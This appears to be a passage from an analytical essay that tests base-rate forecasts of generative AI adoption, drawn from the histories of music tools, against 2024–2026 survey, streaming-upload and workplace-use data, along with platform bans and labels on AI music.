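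The probabilities come from ranks. If k of the five tools had reached a level after a given number of years, the chance that a sixth has done so lies between k/6 and (k + 1)/6, and the forecast uses the midpoint. Four of the five had reached 10 percent after four years, which gives 4.5/6, or 75 percent. For generative AI, the years run from ChatGPT, which qualifies as an affordable product. These figures assume that the tool spreads. To allow for failure, the table also shows each figure multiplied by 50 percent, the chance of success from the longer list of instruments, assuming that failed tools never reach even 10 percent.

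| Level of use in the group | November 2024 | November 2026 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, if the tool spreads | 58% | 75% | 92% |
| 10%, allowing for failure | 29% | 38% | 46% |
| 50%, if the tool spreads | 42% | 42% | 75% |
| 50%, allowing for failure | 21% | 21% | 38% |

The chance of reaching half of a group doesn't rise between 2024 and 2026 because none of the music tools passed that level between its second and fourth years. If generative AI spreads, the median date for reaching half is November 2028, with a 67 percent range from November 2023 to November 2032.

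**Musicians' use.** The group is working musicians in the United States and Britain, and the level is the share who use generative AI in their music work at least once a month. The table's percentages apply directly.

The measure of music output is the share of songs on *Billboard*'s year-end Hot 100 that contain AI-generated sound. In November 2022 no cheap, easy tool could turn a prompt into a finished song with vocals. This prediction therefore counts from the date the public gets one, and the dates in the table move later by the time between November 2022 and that date. The base rates can't forecast the share of new uploads that AI produces, because nobody counted the songs that amateurs made with the five older tools.

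Work use is the share of employed American adults who use generative AI for their jobs at least weekly. The percentages are the same as for musicians because the five histories give no reason to expect office workers to adopt it faster or slower.

**Backlash.** Four of the five tools met public opposition, so Laplace's rule gives a 71 percent chance that a union, a group of performers or a set of copyright owners will campaign or sue against generative AI. In the cases with dates, protests followed a prominent success within about a year, so the deadline for this forecast is one year after the first widely reported success. All four disputes lasted more than four years by the table's dates, so there is an 83 percent chance that opposition, once it begins, will still be active four years later.

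The last prediction is about enforceable restrictions, such as a union contract or a court ruling. The synthesizer faced one 5 years after it first went on sale and the sampler after 12, while the other three tools never did. OpenAI began selling access to its text generator GPT-3 in 2020, so November 2026 is six years after first sale. One of the five tools had faced an enforceable restriction by that point in its history, and the forecast for generative AI is 25 percent.

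## Testing the base rates on AI in music

By December 2026, four years after ChatGPT's release, some of the predictions fixed as of November 2022 can be scored for music. The table compares the base-rate probabilities with the outcomes. The rows on hits count from December 2023, when Suno opened its song generator to the general public, so they cover three years instead of four. This doesn't change the probabilities, because none of the five older tools passed 10 or 50 percent between its third and fourth years.

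| Prediction | If the tool spreads | Allowing for failure | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of working musicians use generative AI monthly | 75% | 38% | probably yes |
| 50% of working musicians do | 42% | 21% | no |
| 10% of year-end Hot 100 songs contain AI-generated sound | 75% | 38% | unknown |
| 50% of year-end Hot 100 songs do | 42% | 21% | unknown |
| Organised opposition within a year of a prominent success | 71% | – | yes |
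| An enforceable restriction | 25% | – | yes, if platform rules count |

### Why surveys of musicians disagree

Published estimates of the share of musicians who use AI range from about 20 percent to 87 percent. Four surveys carried out or published between autumn 2025 and spring 2026 span that range, mostly because their questions differed.

Sonarworks, which sells speaker-correction software and an AI vocalist, paid the magazine Sound On Sound to run one of the four company surveys. Inglis's *AI & Music Tech In 2026* reports that over 70 percent of respondents were working professionals with more than a decade's experience. The other three companies mostly polled their own customers. LANDR's *How Musicians Really Use AI* (2025) covers users of its own service, which includes AI mastering. About 80 percent of respondents to Moises and Water & Music's *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026) came through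 Moises, a practice and production app with AI features. Muse Group's *Do Musicians Really Hate AI?* covers people who use its products, such as the score editor MuseScore and the audio editor Audacity.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound On Sound and Sonarworks | 1,194 | regular use | 21% |
| Sound On Sound and Sonarworks | 1,194 | regular, occasional or experimental use | about 70% |
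| Moises and Water & Music | 1,525 | any music-related use in the past 12 months | 67% |
| Muse Group | 1,200 | already using AI tools | 70% |
| LANDR | 1,241 | use anywhere in the workflow, including promotion | 87% |

The two Sound On Sound rows describe the same people. Owsinski's *Now We Know How Much Musicians Are Using AI Music Tech* reports that about 21 percent use AI regularly and almost 49 percent are still experimenting. Together the two groups make up about 70 percent, in line with the Moises and Muse Group results, so frequency of use explains most of the gap between one in five and 70 percent. Much of the remaining gap between 70 and 87 percent probably comes from counting promotional uses. LANDR asked about 52 uses of AI, including making cover art and researching audiences, and a guitarist who asks a chatbot to draft a press release would count as a user.

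Tracklib asked producers a narrower question, whether they currently use AI in their music production, and the figure was lower again, at 32 percent. That wording leaves out promotion, practice and tools that people tried and then dropped. Tracklib also has a different commercial interest from the others, because song generators give producers an alternative to the samples it licenses.

The Sound On Sound sample leans toward enthusiasts, just as the magazine's synthesizer survey did. Inglis is confident that the results are representative because so many of the respondents are experienced, but experience doesn't make them typical. The customers of an AI company are probably even less typical. Moises and Water & Music describe their sample more carefully, as engaged creators who use digital tools and as a leading indicator of wider adoption.

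### Separating stems and generating songs

The frozen prediction was about generative AI, but these musicians mostly use AI for other things. Their most common use is stem separation, in which software splits a finished recording into parts such as vocals, drums and bass. Neither stem separation nor mastering, the final adjustment of a track's loudness and tone before release, composes new music.

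Among the AI users in the Moises survey, 71 percent had separated stems, 32 percent had used AI for mixing or mastering and 24 percent had generated a full song from a text prompt. When the third of the sample who hadn't used AI or weren't sure is included, those shares fall to about 47, 22 and 16 percent. The pattern is similar in the Sound On Sound data, where Sonarworks reports 58 percent for audio restoration, 34 percent for mastering services and 21 percent for composition tools. Tracklib's producers used song generators the least, with only 6 percent of its AI users, or about 2 percent of all the producers who answered, generating full songs.

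If mastering counts as generative AI, the measurement of uptake would also have to start earlier. LANDR dates its AI mastering tool to twelve years before its 2025 survey, nearly a decade before ChatGPT. A forecaster who includes mastering users but starts counting in 2022 would make AI's uptake look much faster than it was, the same mistake as crediting the DX7 with every synthesizer on the charts.

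Professionals and amateurs also use different tools. In the Moises survey, 78 percent of professionals had used AI in the past year, compared with 60 percent of hobbyists. But song generators are more popular with beginners. Rowland (2025) reports in *New Survey Reveals How 87% of Artists Really Use AI* that 51 percent of LANDR's beginners use them, compared with a quarter of its professionals. Professionals know how to write and record, and they mostly want software to take over tedious work. A beginner who can't sing may want software to do the singing. Three of the five older histories measure adoption by hit records, which professionals make, so those histories are a poor guide to how quickly beginners will take up song generators.

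Muse Group's headline figure, that 82 percent of musicians don't want AI generating their music, combines several answers. Respondents chose the role they would accept for AI, and 18 percent chose help with generating music under their own guidance. The other 82 percent include the 21 percent who would accept suggestions. Tracklib also reports 82 percent against, but it asked about making full songs from text prompts, so the two figures don't independently confirm the same finding.

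None of the surveys measured monthly use of generative AI by working musicians in Britain and the United States, so scoring the prediction requires an estimate. In the surveys, 16 percent of respondents used AI for full songs (Moises), 21 percent used composition tools (Sonarworks) and 29 percent used song generators at any stage (LANDR). If only half of them use such tools every month, the range is 8 to 15 percent. Use has probably grown since, given that 69 percent of LANDR's respondents were using more AI tools than a year earlier. Monthly use has therefore probably reached 10 percent, but it is clearly below half, because even the most favourable sample reaches only 29 percent.

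A forecaster who had written "AI tools" in 2022 instead of "generative AI" could now claim that uptake was well past 50 percent. The base rates did reasonably well on the narrower question of generative AI. They gave a 75 percent chance of reaching 10 percent uptake if the tool spread, and a less than even chance of reaching 50 percent. Discounting for the chance that the tool would fail lowered the 10 percent forecast to 38 percent, which made it less accurate.

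### Uploads to streaming services

The base rates yield no prediction for uploads, but the French streaming service Deezer has published a series of upload figures that looks like a diffusion curve. Deezer's software scans newly delivered tracks for traces that song generators leave in the audio. When the scans began in January 2025, about 10 percent of the tracks delivered each day were fully AI-generated, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer*.

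Deezer published later figures in *18% of all new music uploaded to streaming is fully AI-generated* (2025), *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025) and a November release (2025). Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026) and Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) give more recent ones. Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) reports the announcement that the share passed half in June.

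| Date | Fully AI tracks a day | Reported share | Share on fitted curve | Other tracks a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 12% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 16% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 26% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 31% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 38% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 46% | 95,000 |
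| June 2026 | 90,000 | 50% | 52% | 90,000 |

The fitted column is a logistic curve. Taking logarithms turns that curve into a straight line:

ln(share / (1 − share)) = k(t − t₀)

A least-squares line through the seven points has a growth rate, k, of about 1.48 a year and reaches 50 percent in late May 2026. The 10–90 time is 4.39/1.48, or about three years. The same calculation for drum machines in the biggest American hits gave 8.8 years, but the true figure was at least 13 years.

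Deezer later noted that the June share exceeded 50 percent at its peak, so the share on an ordinary day was probably lower. Leaving June out gives a 10–90 time of 2.9 years, so the estimate doesn't depend on that figure.

The curve fits the past data much better than it forecasts. It predicts that AI tracks will make up 64 percent of deliveries in mid-October 2026. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel 2026), a Deezer announcement from that month, still reports nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, and more than half of deliveries only on peak days. Growth had stalled or at least slowed a great deal. The slowdown was already visible earlier, since the 10–90 time would have been about a year and a half at the pace between January and April 2025, but nearly five years at the pace a year later. The logistic curve for drum machines overshot in the same way.

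The last column of the table helps to explain why. It estimates Deezer's daily uploads of non-AI tracks from its counts of AI tracks and their share of the total. These uploads stayed around 90,000 a day while AI uploads rose ninefold. The inputs are rounded, so the dip in September 2025 may not be real. If musicians had been replacing their own recordings with generated ones, the number of non-AI tracks should have fallen. Instead, the AI tracks added to the total. For AI tracks to reach 90 percent of uploads while non-AI tracks stay at 90,000 a day, uploaders would have to deliver 810,000 AI tracks a day.

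The AI share of uploads doesn't measure the share of musicians who use AI. Suppose that 1,000 accounts each deliver 90 generated songs a day, while 90,000 human acts deliver one recording each. AI songs would make up half of the day's uploads, but the accounts delivering them would be about 1 percent of the uploaders. Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told Michigan Public (2025) that his team had wondered whether the AI tracks came from a new musical scene or a younger generation. Much of the music turned out to be spam. Deezer says the main purpose of uploading these tracks is fraud, in which automated plays collect royalties.

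Other counts give lower shares. Kielty (2026), in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*, describes a scan by SubmitHub, a company that musicians use to send songs to curators, of more than a million songs released in July 2026. SubmitHub's detector classed 23.2 percent as wholly AI-generated and another 15.3 percent as containing AI elements that people had modified. Deezer was receiving more than five million tracks a month by then, so SubmitHub scanned a much smaller set, perhaps with less of the bulk spam. Deezer's system also doesn't usually tag songs like those in the 15.3 percent.

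In SubmitHub's scan, 31 percent of the songs detected as AI had been declared free of AI by the people who submitted them. Some of these may be detection errors, but a count based on declarations would have missed nearly a third of the detected songs. Only 6 percent of respondents to the Sound On Sound survey said they would prefer to conceal their use of AI. The survey covered a different group, and people also conceal more than they admit to in surveys, as the engineers who secretly used Auto-Tune did.

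Deezer says its detector misses about two AI tracks in every 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. Errors that small couldn't produce a rise from 10 to 50 percent. Moussallam's team has acknowledged that the tool recognises only certain generators and that uploaders can get around it, so the true share of AI tracks is probably somewhat higher than reported.

### Listening and hits

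Few people play fully AI-generated songs. Deezer says they account for 1 to 3 percent of its streams, and that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Removing the full 85 percent leaves genuine plays of AI music at 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. Apple Music reports a similar share. In April 2026 its vice-president Oliver Schusser said that more than a third of delivered tracks were wholly AI-generated but drew less than 0.5 percent of listening, according to AppleInsider. *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) links to an analysis that found similar consumption at Spotify and the Chinese company Tencent Music.

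Deezer credits the low figure to its policy of keeping AI songs out of recommendations. That probably contributes, but Apple only began asking distributors to tag AI music in March 2026, so listeners' lack of interest looks like the larger cause. Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, compares the situation to that of OpenAI's video generator Sora, which could make an almost limitless supply of clips that few people wanted to watch.

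The gap between AI's third of uploads and its half a percent of listening exaggerates the lack of interest, though, because uploads are all new and most listening goes to songs from earlier years. If tracks delivered since 2025 drew a tenth of all listening, AI's 0.5 percent of the total would be 5 percent of the listening to those tracks. Tidal, another streaming service, says that 96 percent of its AI tracks had no plays in three months, but it is hard to know how unusual this is without the same figure for new human recordings, many of which also go unplayed.

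AI songs also reach more people than their share of streams suggests. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57 percent of the 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. About three-quarters of the streaming users whom Ipsos surveyed thought they had none. One song in a playlist is a very low threshold for adoption, and people who transfer their libraries may not be typical listeners. Still, the result shows that asking listeners whether they have AI songs would undercount those who do.

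These figures don't settle the prediction about hits. Fully generated songs get under 0.5 percent of listening, so they are very unlikely to fill ten places in a year-end Hot 100. But the prediction covers any AI-generated sound, including a backing vocal or synthetic string part in a song that people otherwise wrote and performed. *Billboard* helps identify AI tracks in its charts with Deezer's detector, which looks for fully generated songs. Hidden use has also kept anyone from dating quiet pitch correction. The two Hot 100 rows will stay open until someone finds a way to detect such use.

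### Bans and labels

The frozen forecast gave a 71 percent chance of organised opposition within a year of AI's first widely reported success in music. A good candidate for that success is "Heart on My Sleeve", an anonymous song of April 2023 with AI imitations of the singers Drake and the Weeknd. Music publishers sued the AI company Anthropic over song lyrics that October, so opposition began about six months after the song, within the forecast's one-year window. The lag is close to that of the older cases. The forecast also gave an 83 percent chance that the opposition would still be active four years after it began. That can't be scored until October 2027, but the opposition was growing in 2026.

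Streaming companies did most of the restricting, which has no close parallel among the five tools. The sequence so far is:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Deezer excludes fully AI tracks from recommendations and, from June, labels them |
| January 2026 | Bandcamp bans music made wholly or substantially by AI |
| March 2026 | Apple Music introduces tags for AI content |
| June 2026 | Tidal labels fully AI tracks and stops paying royalties on them |
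| July 2026 | Deezer says it will delete AI tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for six months; industry bodies plan a voluntary badge |
| August 2026 | Apple Music announces a visible "Made With AI" label |
| 24 November 2026 | Tidal announces a ban on fully AI-generated music from 9 December |

Tidal is the first major streaming service to ban fully AI-generated music outright, according to *Tidal bans 100% AI-generated music in a first for major streaming services* (Hazell, 2026). *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* (Boles, 2026) gives the fullest account. Over the previous 90 days, 43 percent of the tracks delivered to Tidal were wholly AI-generated, and on 6 November the share passed 60 percent. Tidal attributes 94 percent of the AI tracks it has tagged to Suno. It expects to delete about 29 million tracks and turn away 80,000 to 85,000 a day. Songs that people write,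 perform or produce with some help from AI can stay.

Spotify has been milder. In October 2026, it stopped recommending more than 50 million songs that it considered AI spam, but did not delete them (Landymore, 2026, *Tidal Bans AI Music, Moves to Delete 29 Million Slop Songs*). Its "AI Persona" label marks AI-generated artist profiles and also removes them from recommendations, according to Schmahl.

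It is unclear whether these measures fulfil the prediction of an enforceable restriction, because the prediction gave a union contract and a court ruling as examples and didn't mention platforms. Bandcamp's and Tidal's rules are enforceable. If they count, the restriction came about two years after Suno's public release, compared with five years after first sale for the synthesizer and 12 for the sampler, and the 25 percent forecast was too low. The base rate came mostly from instruments that people could use at home, so it was little help in predicting a bottleneck like the one behind the needletime limits.

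The bans govern distribution, so they are unlikely to change the number of musicians who use AI much. Uploaders can turn to other services, much as publishers of library music moved their sessions to Cologne and Brussels. The bans also don't cover a songwriter who generates a bass line. Tidal's ban will change AI's share of uploads, and after 9 December its count of accepted AI tracks will mostly reflect its own policy.

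Boles points out that the ban costs Tidal little, since almost nobody played the tracks. A service whose AI songs earned significant money would have a harder choice, so Tidal's decision isn't strong evidence that Spotify will follow. The ban also hurts musicians whose work the detector wrongly flags. The company behind the detector claims a false positive rate below 0.02 percent. Tidal's own figures imply about 110,000 other tracks a day, so at an error rate of 0.02 percent, Tidal would reject around 20 human recordings daily. Boles found no description of an appeals process.

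Labels are a setback for the normalization of AI music. Nobody labelled songs made with drum machines, and Auto-Tune became nearly universal without a notice on the record. In the Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 80 percent wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. When asked about a favourite artist, however, 45 percent would accept the use of AI to produce, mix or master, while 54 percent would not accept a full track made with little human involvement. Assistive tools could therefore become quietly accepted, as Auto-Tune did, while song generators remain contested.

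### Opinion among listeners and young musicians

Acceptance of AI in music hasn't grown with the use of AI. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Ipsos respondents who used AI of any kind at least weekly rose 13 points to 49 percent, while the share of Americans who considered AI a valuable tool for musicians fell 17 points to 37 percent. Synthesizer players were in a similar position around 1983.

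Muse Group found that users aged 18 to 24 were the most sceptical of AI features, with 28 percent opposed and only 14 percent excited. In the older groups, between 47 and 54 percent described themselves as very open to them. By contrast, young hip-hop and dance producers did much to spread the drum machine and the sampler, which would probably have spread more slowly if the young had resisted them. With AI, new musicians replacing older ones might not raise adoption at all.

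This is based on one company's customers. Muse Group's *Real musicians on AI in music* (2026) covers products that attract people learning an instrument, who may have more reason than most to resent a machine that skips the learning. Half of LANDR's beginners already use song generators, which suggests the opposite. Beginners are not necessarily young, so a survey that recorded both age and musical experience for the same people could show which matters more for uptake over the next ten years.

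## Testing the base rates on AI in other professional work

The five music tools spread among people who mostly chose their own equipment and whose records anyone could hear. Office workers often use whatever their employer provides, and the public rarely sees their work. The forecast frozen at November 2022 still used the same odds of adoption for employed Americans as for musicians. Scoring it shows whether a reference class drawn from music is useful outside music.

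### Copying the census questions

The best evidence comes from a series of national surveys by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. To compare AI with earlier technologies, they borrowed the question wording in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) from the Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey behind the US unemployment rate. From October 1984, its interviewers asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. Bick and colleagues asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" and also asked about use outside the job.

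The two surveys don't match perfectly. Bick and colleagues first defined generative AI and gave examples, and the quarter of respondents who had never heard of it skipped the remaining questions. The government asked about computers "at home", while Bick and colleagues asked about any use outside the job so that people could count a chatbot on their phone.

Respondents come from an online panel, which isn't a random sample. Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match the census on age, education, occupation and other traits, then compared the results with other surveys. A second online panel gave almost the same share of users, 41 percent compared with 40. The Pew Research Center, which samples postal addresses and includes people without internet access, found in February 2024 that 27 percent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29 percent later that year.

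*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, as accepted by *Management Science*, reports that 45 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024. Among workers, 27 percent had used it for their job in the previous week, 10 percent on every workday and 17 percent on only some. The February 2025 working paper gave about 40 percent for adults and 23 percent for workers over the same period, so the revision raised the estimates by at least as much as half a year of growth.

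The table combines two 2026 series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, with three measures from *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a FRED Blog post published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The last two rows cover roughly the same period. The newest wave dates from May 2026.

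| Measure | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Employed adults who used it for work last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which people use it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also reports growth, with 49 percent of adults using chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, and 24 percent using them daily. The 49 percent figure is lower than Bick and colleagues' mainly because Pew includes people over 65, of whom 23 percent use chatbots. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they ever use one. The newer wording leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so the real rise may be larger than 16 points.

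The frozen forecast for work concerned weekly use, so the third row of the table decides it.

| Share of workers using generative AI weekly | If the tool spreads | Allowing for failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by November 2024 | 58% | 29% | yes (27%) |
| 50% by November 2024 | 42% | 21% | no |
| 10% by November 2026 | 75% | 38% | yes |
| 50% by November 2026 | 42% | 21% | almost certainly no |

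The last outcome is inferred from the trend in weekly use, which grew by about 1.6 percentage points a quarter and at that rate would reach about 42 percent by November 2026.

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score:

B = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The four forecasts in the first column score 0.15. Those in the second score 0.24, barely better than always saying 50 percent, because the discount for failure lowered the probability of reaching a level that AI easily passed. All four forecasts describe the same curve, so they amount to a single test.

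### PCs and the internet as rival classes

A forecaster in 2022 could reasonably have ignored music and looked at the personal computer and the internet, which reached offices everywhere. Bick and colleagues measure adoption from each technology's first mass-market product, which they date to the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. Three popular home computers had gone on sale in 1977, and starting there would make the PC look four years slower. Bick and colleagues chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. That method at least doesn't depend on the adoption data, but a forecaster can't check ChatGPT's reasoning.

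The next table adds milestones from the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). The years to 50 percent for the PC and the internet are interpolated between published points. The music column gives the median for the five tools among makers of hits, counted from when an affordable product appeared.

| Milestone | PC | Internet | Music tools | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
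| 20% of adults | 3 years | 2 years | – | under 2 years |
| 40% of adults | 12 years | 5 years | – | under 2 years |
| 50% of the group | about 15 years | about 6 years | 6 years | about 2.4 years |
| 25% of workers, for their job | 3 years | – | – | under 2 years |
| 50% of workers, weekly | – | – | 6 years | about 5 years, on trend |

For use of any kind, AI spread faster than any of the reference classes predicted. The internet was the closer of the two rival classes, but AI took about half as long to reach 60 percent of adults. AI's 2.4 years to reach half falls between the sampler and the drum machine, within the music tools' range of 1 to 10 years, but a range that wide is easy to fall within.

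The music median best predicted weekly use of generative AI at work. If the trend since August 2024 continues, more than half of workers will use it weekly by around the beginning of 2028, about five years after ChatGPT's release, compared with six years for the music tools. The PC was a good predictor at first, with 25 percent of workers using one by 1984, but its overall use didn't reach 40 percent until the early 1990s. Use at work probably reached that level a few years earlier, which would still be much slower than AI.

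Most of AI's early lead over the PC came from use outside work. In 2024, 34 percent of adults used generative AI outside their jobs, while 5 percent used a computer at home in 1984. In Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming explains the gap by describing the PC and the internet as base layers. A PC was a large purchase, and getting online meant paying for a modem and a subscription. ChatGPT required no such purchases because people already had the equipment. The PC's adoption timeline therefore includes years when people were still buying hardware, a step AI users could skip. Auto-Tune had the same advantage among engineers who already owned Pro Tools.

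The PC is also an unreliable guide to who adopts generative AI first. Educated and higher-paid workers led the uptake of both. But women used computers at work more than men did in 1984, because secretaries and other administrative staff took them up early. Men use generative AI more than women do, and administrative staff use it much less than one would expect from their tasks.

### Software developers

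In the published figures, no profession has taken up AI faster than computing. The main series comes from the annual user survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. According to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), 44 percent of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025.

A logistic curve through those three points has a 10–90 time of five to six years. Half of developers were using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, about as fast as hip-hop producers took up the affordable sampler and much faster than the six-year median. The frozen forecast gave a 42 percent chance of half of developers using AI by November 2024. A forecaster using either the PC or the internet as a base rate would have expected it far later.

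Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) lists two reasons for caution. People choose to take the survey, which Stack Overflow promotes mostly through its own site and mailing list. Stack Overflow also changed the wording in 2026 to ask about AI tools or agents "in your role at work". An agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Bick and colleagues' national survey, an independent check on the level of use, finds that about 80 percent of computer programmers use AI.

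Developers also use generative AI often. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73 percent of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. Among daily users of any AI tool, about a third spend four or more hours a day with it. The survey's website gives 80 percent as the share of respondents who use AI for at least an hour a day, but the breakdown by hours suggests that this figure also describes only daily users.

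Developers are selective about what they use AI for. When they develop with it, 67 percent generate code in areas they already know and 61 percent debug, but only 20 percent use it to deploy, run or repair live systems, where a mistake reaches customers. Agents are still spreading quickly. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 59 percent of respondents used them at work, up from 31 percent in the 2025 survey, though most people still supervise them.

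Developers' opinion of AI worsened as their use of it grew. Tech Brew (2025) reports that the share with a favourable view fell from 70 to 60 percent between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, while the share who distrusted its accuracy rose from 31 to 46 percent. Use among developers rose by 17 points over the same year. Falling approval did not visibly slow adoption, just as the protests of 2009 did not visibly slow the use of Auto-Tune.

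Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 62 percent of views were favourable and 21.5 percent unfavourable. It also reports that the share with some trust in AI's output rose from 31 to 87 percent in a year. Most of that rise probably comes from a change in the answer options. The 2026 options included trusting AI when the output is easy to verify, which 48 percent chose, and trusting it only for low-risk tasks. Someone who distrusted AI in 2025 could pick either without having changed their mind.

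### Teachers, publicists and medical secretaries

Since August 2025, Bick, Blandin and colleagues have also asked workers about individual tasks (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). They identify each person's occupation, show the ten tasks that a government database rates most important for it, and ask which ones the person does and which they regularly use AI for. Nearly 14,000 workers had answered by May 2026.

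The summary in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) shows that AI use varies widely by occupation. Public relations specialists use AI at about the same rate as programmers, near 80 percent, and special education teachers are at 70.9 percent. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants are at 16.8 percent, although researchers who score jobs by how much AI could help with them had predicted 61 percent. Receptionists are at 7.6 percent. Some of these figures are based on few respondents, so the 49 percent for laundry and dry-cleaning workers should be treated with caution.

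AI uptake passed half among both public relations specialists and special education teachers within four years, which was slightly less likely than not according to the base rates. Uptake among receptionists hasn't passed a tenth, which had a one-in-four chance. No single figure for "professional work" would have been a good forecast for all of these jobs.

There are enough occupations for a rough check on calibration. The table treats each occupation as a separate group and compares the frozen odds with the share of occupations past each level.

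| Level of use in the group | Forecast for November 2026, if the tool spreads | Allowing for failure | Share of occupations past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 38% | more than 80% |
| 50% | 42% | 21% | 40% |

The match at 50 percent makes the forecast look more accurate than it should, because the occupation figures count any use for the job, while the forecast was about weekly use. Across all workers, about 87 percent of users use AI weekly, so roughly 58 percent of an occupation's members must use AI at all for half of them to use it weekly. By interpolation, about 31 percent of occupations meet that standard. However, the survey's midpoint was about a year before the forecast's deadline, and use has grown since. The occupations also share one technology and one economy, so they provide far fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

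Bick and colleagues think workers' control over their own work explains much of the variation in adoption. Workers with a lot of autonomy often adopt more than the exposure scores predict, while privacy rules and liability hold back people who handle sensitive records. A hospital decides which software can be used with patient records, much as the record labels' licensing company decided how many hours of records the BBC could play. The music tools had few such gatekeepers, so their base rates fit a freelance publicist better than a medical secretary.

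Creative work beyond music appears to fall in between. Berklee (2026), the Boston music college, commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 video creators, musicians, marketers and music supervisors. Nineteen percent of respondents use generative AI to find or make music for video, while 45.5 percent save sounds from TikTok and Instagram. Choosing a soundtrack is only part of their work, so the share who use AI for any part of it is at least 19 percent.

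Writers and illustrators organised against AI, as the base rates had predicted. Three American illustrators sued the companies behind the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney in January 2023. That September, Hollywood's screenwriters ended a strike of nearly five months with a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI, though writers may still use it if the studio agrees. The contract is an enforceable restriction of the kind the forecast described, which it had given only a 25 percent chance by November 2026. Like the British union's John Morton in 1985, the screenwriters were mostly protecting jobs and pay.

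### First use and deep use

A worker who asks a chatbot one question a week and a programmer who spends half the day with an agent both count as users. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that counting both as adoption makes AI seem to spread much faster than it does. They compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to be large but gradual. In their account, a new capability has to become a product, then people have to learn to use it, and then organisations and laws have to change around it, and better models speed up only the first of these steps.

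They write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but the feature has spread only when they use it for something that matters. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

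They also object to a popular chart of how quickly apps reached 100 million users, which ranks ChatGPT first at two months. Several of the other apps were social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join. The chart also ends before ChatGPT's growth slowed. It apparently took another year to go from 100 to 200 million users.

The national surveys support much of this. In May 2026, 39.2 percent of workers had used AI in the previous week, but AI was used in only 6.3 percent of all work hours. If users work average hours, the average user spent about 16 percent of the work week using AI, or a little over six hours out of 40. The same calculation gives 14.5 percent for August 2024. Between the two dates, the number of weekly users grew by 39 percent, while the time each spent using AI grew by only about 11 percent.

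Use is just as limited when measured by task. On more than 40 percent of tasks, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but a majority use it on fewer than 3 percent, and no task has more than 70 percent of workers using it. JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by a company that makes programming tools, found the same pattern among software firms, nearly all of which have tried AI but few of which have fully integrated it.

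Organisations lag behind their employees too. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from the end of 2025 in which about 18 percent of firms and about 41 percent of workers used AI. TechInformed reports another survey in which 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. The 18 and 78 percent figures can both be right, because most firms are small and a few large ones employ many people.

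Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a reply by the writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of the "AI 2027" scenario, who gives great weight to AI that improves its own design. They answer that better design can't remove obstacles outside the AI itself. A stronger objection uses the adoption data, starting with their own example of thinking models. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Use had been low because people had to choose a model themselves and few understood the choice, not because they needed years to change their habits.

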